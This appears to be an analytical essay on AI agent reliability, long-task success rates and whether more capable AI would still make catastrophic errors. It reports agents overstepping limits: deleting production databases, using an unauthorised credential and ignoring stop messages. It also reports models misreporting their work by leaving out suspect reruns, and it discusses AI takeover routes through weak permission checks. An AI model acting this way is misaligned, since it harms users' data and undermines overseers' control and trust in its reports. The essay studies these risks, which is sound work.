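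Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. At 80% success, the horizons were 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and a little over an hour for Opus 4.6. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the length of task by a factor of about ten.

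The test is nearly too easy to measure newer models reliably. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A January update had raised the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but METR (2026) acknowledged that the larger set still had relatively few tasks that could challenge the latest models.

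The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor may also not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

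METR's original tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on an updated set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

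The gap may be wider inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI with an extrapolation from METR's tests. The extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Matching the models more carefully shrinks the gap to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Part of it may come from the extrapolation, which relies on a separate index of capabilities, and part from requests that no agent could have fulfilled. Even so, the gap is large, and success rates on tidy tasks are evidently a poor guide to success rates on untidy ones.

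### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fitted METR's early data. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

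success(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is pⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis had added a second number, k, to the formula:

success(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the risk per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Every model tested had a k significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, while humans had about 0.37. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two versions give:

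| | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

Falling risk is good news for very long tasks and bad news for anyone who needs high reliability on short ones.

An agent's average risk of failure per minute can fall over the course of a task because tasks differ, even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent fails half of all tasks within the first few minutes and does the other half perfectly. The average risk per minute would fall steeply, though no single run became safer. Some evidence suggests that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a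 third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

These curves are unreliable far from the middle. With the human value of k, 0.37, a person with a ten-hour horizon could be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than half a second, which is absurd. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects the true figure to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%.

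### Reliability apart from average accuracy

An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts might always succeed on four out of five tasks, in which case its owner can learn which tasks to give it. Or it might have an 80% chance of success on every task, in which case it will succeed five times in a row on the same task only 33% of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to separate such cases. It divides reliability into four parts:

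- Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it runs the same task again.
- Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change, or suddenly breaks down.
- Predictability is whether its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks constraints, and how bad the consequences are.

In tests of 14 models on two sets of agent tasks, recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. This is the best direct evidence that capability and reliability do not improve at the same pace. However, the models are now several generations old, and no failure on these tasks could have hurt anyone.

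The severity of failures is the hardest part to test. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic. Suppose an agent fails 1,000 times, wasting ten minutes in 999 cases and destroying 10,000 hours of work in the other. A tester who examines 100 of the failures at random has a 90% chance of missing the bad one and would then put the average loss at ten minutes, when it is actually about ten hours. The same review recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, not just the final result, because an agent can do something dangerous on the way to the right answer.

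### Random errors and systematic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether the errors of more capable models are consistent, as they would be if a model pursued the wrong goal, or random, like those behind many industrial accidents. They split the average error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose one agent always sets a substation's voltage 4 kilovolts too high, while another sets it 4 too high half the time and 4 too low the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

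They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more thought, but that does not fully explain the result. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were about as accurate as shorter ones but substantially more incoherent.

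Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they became more random or stayed about the same, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their random error (variance), which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

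Trying several times and combining the answers reduces random errors. Averaging E answers from o4-mini divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but not for actions such as switching off a power station, where an agent can't make many attempts and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics on the forum LessWrong, including RobertM, replied that the paper overstates its case. One weakness is that incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and a larger one has 2 and 8, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although variance falls by 84%. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had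 no badly chosen training goals, and that bias from such goals could come to dominate as models improve.

The link between randomness and accidents is also weak, because an unintended error can be consistent. An agent that wrongly believes every generator follows the official voltage requirements will make the same error on every run, and so will its copies. The study is better evidence about how repeatable errors are than about whether they were intentional.

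### Three deletions in 2026

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, used the coding agent Claude Code to move another website onto the cloud account that hosted his course platform. He later wrote that the agent had advised keeping the two projects separate, but he combined them because sharing was slightly cheaper. Both used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment according to a file listing what exists. Grigorev had changed computers without copying the file, so Terraform began building duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. The agent then loaded the old file, which listed the real course platform, and proposed a Terraform command that destroys everything on the list. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let it run. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work along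 with the automatic backups. Amazon, the cloud provider, found a hidden copy and restored the data about a day later.

In April Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, described a faster accident. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a test environment when a password didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane had created the credential for managing web addresses, but Railway's system let it delete anything. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so both were gone within about nine seconds. Railway recovered the data a few days later and changed the command to delay deletions.

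A smaller case shows how a test can mislead. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw sort a practice inbox for weeks without trouble. In February, Yue connected it to a real inbox and told it to ask before acting. The real inbox, unlike the practice one, was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost that instruction. It began deleting emails and continued despite messages telling it to stop, so Yue ran to the computer and shut it down.

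| | The model's mistake | Excessive permissions | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Didn't check what the old file listed | Could destroy live systems with one approval | Deleted with the database |
| PocketOS | Guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | A credential for web addresses could delete storage | In the same volume |
| Yue's inbox | Lost the instruction to ask first | Could delete emails without confirmation | Not the deciding factor |

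In the first two cases, ordinary precautions would have made the model's mistake only a nuisance. People make such mistakes too. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted a live database, and the company lost about six hours of data because several of its backup methods had not been working. But narrower permissions would not have improved the PocketOS agent's guess, and a more careful agent would have asked before using a credential that nobody had given it.

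These accounts all come from the people affected, who know what happened to their data but can only infer why the agent acted. When asked, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed without checking. That matches the events, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes the real cause.

Such stories can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody has counted how many times agents worked on live systems without deleting anything. If ten deletions became public in a year in which agents completed 100 million comparable tasks, the reported rate would be one in ten million. If only one deletion in 1,000 became public, the actual rate would be one in 10,000. Reported incidents could also rise solely because agents are used more widely. Comparing agents fairly with human engineers would require the same figures for the engineers, who mostly don't publish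 their accidents either.

### What agents know about their own failures

An agent that recognised its mistakes could stop and ask for help. Epoch AI's studies of research work suggest that current agents do not reliably recognise their mistakes. The studies also show agents recognising a problem and failing to report it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a model. The test compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain after a correction for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not help.

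Both models' reports made their results look better than they were. Each model had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score, and its working notes showed that it knew this. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Because the models knew the problem with reruns, some of it may count as misalignment rather than a mistake under the distinction Shah and colleagues draw.

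A second study found something closer to an honest mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) judged models on Epoch's own work by the standards Epoch applies to employees. It tested six models on 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models. An agent running a power grid could similarly report a faulty voltmeter's readings as a discovery about the grid.

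*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious problem for any plan to let agents check themselves. In the recovery formula, c is the share of mistakes an agent catches, and an agent that overrates its first draft will have a low c even if it makes few mistakes.

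METR (2026) saw related problems in a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, which it tested in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. An agent that optimises the wrong measure may carry out every step correctly without detecting the mistake.

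### From present agents to far more capable ones

Today's failure rates will not last long. Hong and colleagues had to drop a chart-making task from their study because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. In January, Cotra expected a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that forecast was much too low.

The trend in METR's data gives a rough idea of how reliability would improve with capability. Ord reports that k has changed little as models have improved, so almost all the progress has come from a lower risk at every stage of a task. If k stays at 0.6, an agent that is 99% reliable on an eight-hour task would need a 50% horizon of about 9,300 hours, or more than four and a half years of human work. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America says METR's original plot showed, growing from 12 hours to 9,300 would take a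 little over three years. With a constant risk, reaching the same reliability would take less than two. Reliability keeps improving in both cases, but much later than the 50% horizon suggests, and 99% is still far below what a power grid needs. All this assumes that the curve holds for tasks hundreds of times longer than the longest anyone has measured well.

The kinds of error today's agents make are weaker evidence of how highly capable agents would fail. In each of the three deletions, the agent could have found the crucial fact by reading a file or asking a question. Similarly, in the Ariane 5 accident, all the data existed but nobody compared them. A highly capable agent would presumably make such checks, but it could still meet a case like the Comet's, in which nobody has recognised the crucial fact. Present agents offer little evidence about how it would cope, because most of their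 failures have much simpler causes.

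## Whether greater capability would end catastrophic errors

Nobody has a highly capable agent to test, so whether one would still make catastrophic errors is mostly a matter of argument. A writer called juggins argues that it would in *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. The argument has four premises:

- Agents acquire skills by trying, failing and correcting themselves, and theoretical knowledge can't fully replace this.
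- However skilled an agent becomes, there are always harder tasks.
- What an agent learns on some tasks carries over only imperfectly to others.
- Agents attempt tasks that they can't yet do reliably.

If all four are true, a superintelligence will still fail at some things, and its failures may be worse than ours because it will be doing more powerful things. Some readers found this reassuring, but juggins replied that it makes superintelligence more dangerous, because an AI that could kill everyone on purpose could also do so by accident, for example by getting some very advanced physics wrong.

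### Whether skill requires failure

Practice helps only if it comes with good feedback. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human experts and reproduces a list of professions grouped by how well their members perform. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters do well, while stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists do badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. An agent trying to prevent national blackouts gets little such feedback, since a year without a blackout is weak evidence that it did anything right.

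Some failures also end the learning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent that must eventually act optimally in any computable environment. In some of these environments, the best reward follows an action that has looked bad a thousand times. The agent can never rule anything out, so it has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues prove that any given event will then either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or become so limited that it can no longer destroy itself. (The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-perfect rewards forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.)

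A sensible agent wouldn't aim for this kind of optimality, because it would have to try actions that might be catastrophic. It can ask someone who knows instead. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can either act or ask a mentor at each step, and that has to get through every step without a catastrophe. Most results in learning theory guarantee only that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Here the total risk over all steps has to shrink towards zero, because an agent with an average risk of one in 1,000 per step would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within a million steps.

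Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking a mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent's total risk approaches the mentor's as the number of steps grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help also shrinks.

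An agent can learn some dangerous tasks from a mentor without failing at them first. But this only makes the agent about as safe as the mentor, and a highly capable agent may do its riskiest work on problems that nobody has solved before.

Written knowledge helps too. One commenter on juggins's post pointed out that schools and books exist so that people can learn from others' failures. juggins agreed, but replied that this knowledge came from somebody trying things, and that none exists for something radically new. The commenter answered that existing data probably contain a lot of know-how that nobody has extracted. Past accidents include examples of both, since the data that would have saved Ariane 5 were already in the files, while the Comet's engineers needed another test.

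In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee notes that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the light bulb's filament. Lee asked the philosopher Nick Bostrom whether a superintelligence could avoid such testing. Bostrom said that a smarter designer would search a huge space of designs for one that works even if the measurements are somewhat wrong, like Lego bricks that click into place. His answer seems right for many inventions, but the designer must know which measurements might be wrong.

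Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate how many experiments intelligence can save. In Luuk's model, an agent with intelligence β picks a productive experiment with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of all possible experiments is productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β)r

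When r is 10%, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first learns 4.8 times as fast. As productive experiments become rarer, this advantage rises towards a limit of 9, the ratio of the two β values.

The model assumes that intelligence affects only which experiment an agent chooses. A real agent might also design faster experiments, run many at once or learn more from each. A ceiling equal to the ratio of two intelligence levels also restricts little if that ratio is 1,000. Luuk's more useful point is that experiments take time. In the simulations, even an agent that chose experiments perfectly needed about 95 times as long when each physical experiment took 100 times as long as a digital one.

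### Whether an agent has to attempt what it can't do

There will always be harder tasks, but many of them are harmless. A superintelligence could fail at mathematical problems forever without hurting anyone. Catastrophic errors would persist only if some of the tasks just beyond its abilities were dangerous and it attempted them.

Imperfect generalisation can hide which tasks carry a risk of catastrophic error. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee relies on similar situations being similarly safe. Two days on the Spanish grid might look almost the same to an agent whose data leave out the generators' protection settings, yet a command that is safe on one day might be disastrous on the other. A more capable agent would probably find more of these hidden differences, but it would also work in less familiar situations.

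People and today's AI agents tend to attempt more than they can reliably do, but this isn't inevitable, because an agent can refuse. One reason it might fail to refuse is the *optimizer's curse*, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimate of each has a random error. The plan that looks best will typically look better than it is by about 3.2 times the standard deviation of the errors. With a million plans the figure is about 4.9, so an agent that compares more plans will typically overestimate the one it picks by more. An agent that knows how large its errors tend to be can correct for this by discounting estimates that look too good.

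Hägele and colleagues report a survey that might suggest greater intelligence makes agents less consistent. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and other people ranked them by how coherently they behave. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the survey measures opinions, and people may simply notice more contradictions in a politician's behaviour than in an ant's.

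### How mistakes might nearly vanish

Another commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* expects mistakes to disappear almost completely above some extreme level of intelligence. The commenter argues that a truly intelligent agent would build simulations out of millions of identical parts. Every carbon atom obeys the same rules, so the agent would have to learn them only once. It could use simulated atoms to build a fast model of molecules, use the molecules to model cells, and continue up to people and the whole world. Each simulation would have few unknown numbers, so it would need little data and stay accurate in unfamiliar situations.

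Simulating systems from basic physics could prevent some errors. A detailed enough simulation of the metal around a Comet airliner's window might have revealed that the earlier strength test had made the metal resist cracking. But an agent that knows the rules for atoms also needs to know where the atoms are, and two power grids that obey the same physics can have different relay settings. Each fast model also leaves out some details of the slower model it approximates, so the agent has to judge which details don't matter. Where chaos magnifies small errors, even an agent with a perfect set of rules can make only limited forecasts.

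An agent doesn't need a perfect forecast if it knows when its forecast is poor. Sotala retells a story about a firefighter whose crew was spraying a kitchen fire with water. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that kind. The firefighter couldn't explain what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed almost immediately. The main fire was in a basement that nobody knew about. The firefighter had a false model of the house and avoided disaster by noticing that it didn't fit what was happening in the room.

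A highly capable agent could systematically leave wide safety margins, try things on a small scale, choose steps it can undo, and wait for more information when the stakes are high. Suppose it accurately estimates each action's chance of catastrophe and acts only when that chance is below one in a million. Then 1,000 actions a year would cause, on average, less than one catastrophe in 1,000 years.

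Such small estimates are hard to make accurate. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that the argument behind an estimate can be wrong. Suppose an agent believes its actions carry an average risk of one in a million, but one in 100 of its safety arguments has a serious flaw, and actions with flawed arguments have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk is then at least 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times what the agent believes. To bring the extra risk down to one in a million, the agent would have to make such flaws 100 times rarer. It could do this by checking its arguments in several independent ways, but confirming that it had succeeded would take a lot of experience.

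Waiting isn't always safe. An agent watching the voltage rise in Spain at 12:32 could have caused a blackout by doing nothing. Caution works best for actions that can be delayed, such as releasing a new microbe or rebuilding the grid's control software. These probably include many of the most dangerous actions.

### What chess can predict

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. People can't predict the moves of Stockfish or Deep Blue, but they can easily predict that Stockfish will win. The page argues that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

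Greater capability works well for chess, but winning a game is different from avoiding accidents. The chess engine Stockfish only has to play better than its opponent. Each new version beats the previous one, so the earlier versions must have made mistakes, yet they still beat every human. An agent running a power grid has no opponent whose mistakes can offset its own. To avoid a blackout, its decisions have to be good enough to keep the grid running, however much better they are than a human's.

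A chess move also can't harm anything outside the game, whereas a catastrophic error is usually harm that the agent wasn't tracking while it pursued something else. Even in chess, skill can't save some positions. With only a king, Stockfish will lose to any beginner who has a king and queen and knows how to checkmate with them.

Lee argues that chess is a misleading example because its rules are simple and both players see the whole board. But hidden information alone doesn't seem to be the barrier. A reader replied that DeepMind's AlphaStar beats almost all humans at StarCraft, a war game in which players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. AlphaStar's programs, however, each practised for up to 200 years of game time, and losing had no consequence beyond a restart. KataGo had similar practice at Go and still lost to a weak program that played strangely.

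So the analogy is more convincing about conflict than about accidents. One of juggins's critics made the same point by asking whether an error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affects humanity's superiority over chimpanzees. It doesn't, because chimpanzees are worse at almost everything that would matter in a conflict with us. However, humans' greater intelligence didn't prevent accidents such as Chernobyl.

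### More actions with fewer errors each

Suppose an agent takes N risky actions a year and each has a probability e of causing a catastrophe. Then

expected catastrophes a year = N × e

An agent can therefore become much more reliable while the total number of catastrophes rises. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and assumes that errors are independent.

| | Risky actions a year | Risk per action | Expected catastrophes a year | Chance of at least one |
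|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable agent | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| More capable agent, same work | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| More capable agent, much more work | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Less capable agent, much more work | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a year and causes a catastrophe once in every 10,000 actions would cause an average of 0.1 catastrophes a year. A more capable agent that is 100 times as reliable would cause an average of 1 a year if people had it take a million actions. If the less capable agent would otherwise have taken those million actions, the better agent would prevent 99 catastrophes a year. If people added the extra actions only because the better agent was more reliable, it would add 0.9 catastrophes a year.

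Errors may also be correlated. If there is a 1% chance that all copies of an agent share a flaw that would cause 100 catastrophes, the expected number is still 1, but the chance of any catastrophe is only 1%. Most years would look safe, and the owners would have little warning. The model also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, although an agent with more powerful tools could do more damage with each error.

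Total harm doesn't have to rise as an activity grows. Flying became 39 times safer in about fifty years while passenger numbers grew roughly tenfold, so fewer people died each year. But airlines could learn from their accidents, which isn't possible if the first accident is one that nobody can recover from.

### What makes exposure grow

Competition is one reason people might give agents more risky work than they should. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

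Players chose Unsafe often, and about equally often whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. Their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had just chosen Safe, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their preregistered predictions failed. The setbacks affected only the player who took the risk. An AI company's catastrophic error would mostly hurt other people, so the company has even less reason to be careful.

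Greater safety can encourage racing too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing permanently when the risk is low, but not when it is high. If better agents make each step safer, firms may take more steps.

Growing trust can also keep catastrophic errors from becoming rarer as agents improve. Suppose a grid company will tolerate 0.01 expected blackouts a year and gives its agent more control whenever the expected number falls below that. Then the agent can improve forever without making blackouts any rarer, and the company gets cheaper power instead. A commenter on juggins's post expects people to become less cautious with each year that passes without a disaster, and to let AI systems handle their email, bank accounts and investments with little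 oversight.

More capable agents can attempt more ambitious projects, which can create new risks. Nobody worries much today about accidents in engineering a continent's climate, because nobody can do it. An agent that could almost do it would create that risk. juggins calls such tasks the agent's "stretch zone".

People can still decide how much control to hand over to AI agents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. If they are right, exposure to catastrophic errors will depend mainly on human rules and habits. But people would face competition and learn to trust agents that usually work, which could lead them to hand over more.

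### Permanent safety and perpetual motion

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim, comparing control of a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says we would have to write the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more while it modifies itself. He thinks people can keep up for a while, but not indefinitely.

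Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break arguments from the same podcast into premises, and compared Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks people can manage such risks by developing AI gradually and finding countermeasures. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

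The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong, because the conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion and no known law keeps the risk from AI above some minimum. Software also doesn't have to be free of bugs to be safe, since most bugs don't cause catastrophes. What matters is how the risk changes over time. If hₜ is the chance of catastrophe in year t, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is

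(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

This is above zero whenever the yearly risks add up to a finite total, provided that none of them is 100%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no catastrophe in 100 years | In 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 91% | 0 |
| 1% in the first year, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A constant yearly risk makes catastrophe certain eventually, but a 1% risk that halves every year adds up to only 2% in total (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …). Even with a constant risk, catastrophe may be very far off. In the middle row, the chance of avoiding it is still 91% after 10,000 years.

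The chance of ever having a catastrophe depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. The risk of dying on a flight halved about every nine or ten years. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe from a powerful agent started at 1% and fell at that rate, the chance of one ever happening would be about 13%.

An increase in the number of risky actions can offset a fall in the risk of each one. Suppose the risk per action falls by 90% each year. If the number of risky actions grows fivefold each year, the yearly risk halves, as in the table's last row. If it grows tenfold, the yearly risk stays at 1% and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If it grows twentyfold, the yearly risk doubles, and the expected total number of catastrophes exceeds one within seven years.

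Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show one case in which the total risk can stay finite. Something with a constant chance of being destroyed will eventually be lost, but it has some chance of lasting forever if it keeps making copies of itself in different places, and the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time. If each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in a given year and the owner replaces lost ones, six copies have a one-in-a-million chance of all being lost in the same year. Adding two copies each time the collection's age grows tenfold is enough to keep the total risk finite.

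Keeping several copies of something does not protect it against a failure that destroys them all at once. If the yearly risk of such a failure stays constant, however small, eventual loss is certain. Copies of an agent share the same mistaken beliefs, so copying an agent does little to prevent catastrophic errors.

Self-modification is the more serious part of Yampolskiy's argument, because a safety record is weaker evidence about a system that keeps changing. *Survival Strategies* (2008) also finds that surviving through intelligence is problematic for something that can modify itself, and illustrates this with the halting problem. *Designing for perpetual control* imagines a machine that learns and rewrites itself forever. If only a tiny fraction of the paths it could take are safe, the essay asks, won't it eventually leave them?

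A perpetual learning machine would eventually make a catastrophic error if it changed at random. But people can balance a stick on one hand, even though almost all of its possible positions are fallen ones, because they keep correcting it. A machine that checks each change before making it could stay safe in the same way, if it can recognise the dangerous changes in time. A commenter on the essay adds that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same argument would show that we can't keep ourselves safe either. The commenter doesn't find this comforting, because more intelligence brings both greater dangers and better ways to deal with them.

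### Agents that seek power

The same limits that cause accidents would hinder an AI that tried to take over. Lee doubts that an AI could secretly build an army of tiny robots, because this would require years of trial and error, expensive machinery and a lot of human help. If a plan has 30 untested steps, each with a 95% chance of working, and any failure ruins it, the plan has only about a 21% chance of working. A failed attempt might also alert people while they can still shut the AI down.

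But the AI could choose a plan with fewer untested steps, or correct its mistakes as it went. One of juggins's critics suggests that a takeover might be no harder than a problem humans could solve with 1,000 years of thought and 100 simultaneous attempts, only one of which has to succeed. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be more than 99%. juggins mostly agrees, and expects that wiping out humanity would be difficult for a superintelligence for only a short time.

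Luuk describes two ways an AI could avoid slow experiments. A dangerous system may already exist, protected only by a weak permission check, or the AI may be able to do everything it needs on computers, where experiments are fast. This suggests protecting permissions first. In Luuk's simulations of digital work, mandatory approval delays cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Such delays would also slow accidents, because they give people time to notice an error before the next step.

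An AI seeking power could also cause a catastrophe by accident. It might release a computer worm to gain access to a few data centres, only for the worm to spread and shut down hospitals and power grids across the world. The AI's limited ability to predict and control the worm would then have made its takeover fail, but people would still have been harmed.

### Building a successor

A highly capable agent may one day have to decide whether to build an agent smarter than itself. Like its own developers, it couldn't predict everything its successor would do, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. Even the commenter who expects simulation to remove almost all mistakes makes an exception here, because simulating a smarter agent in full detail amounts to building it.

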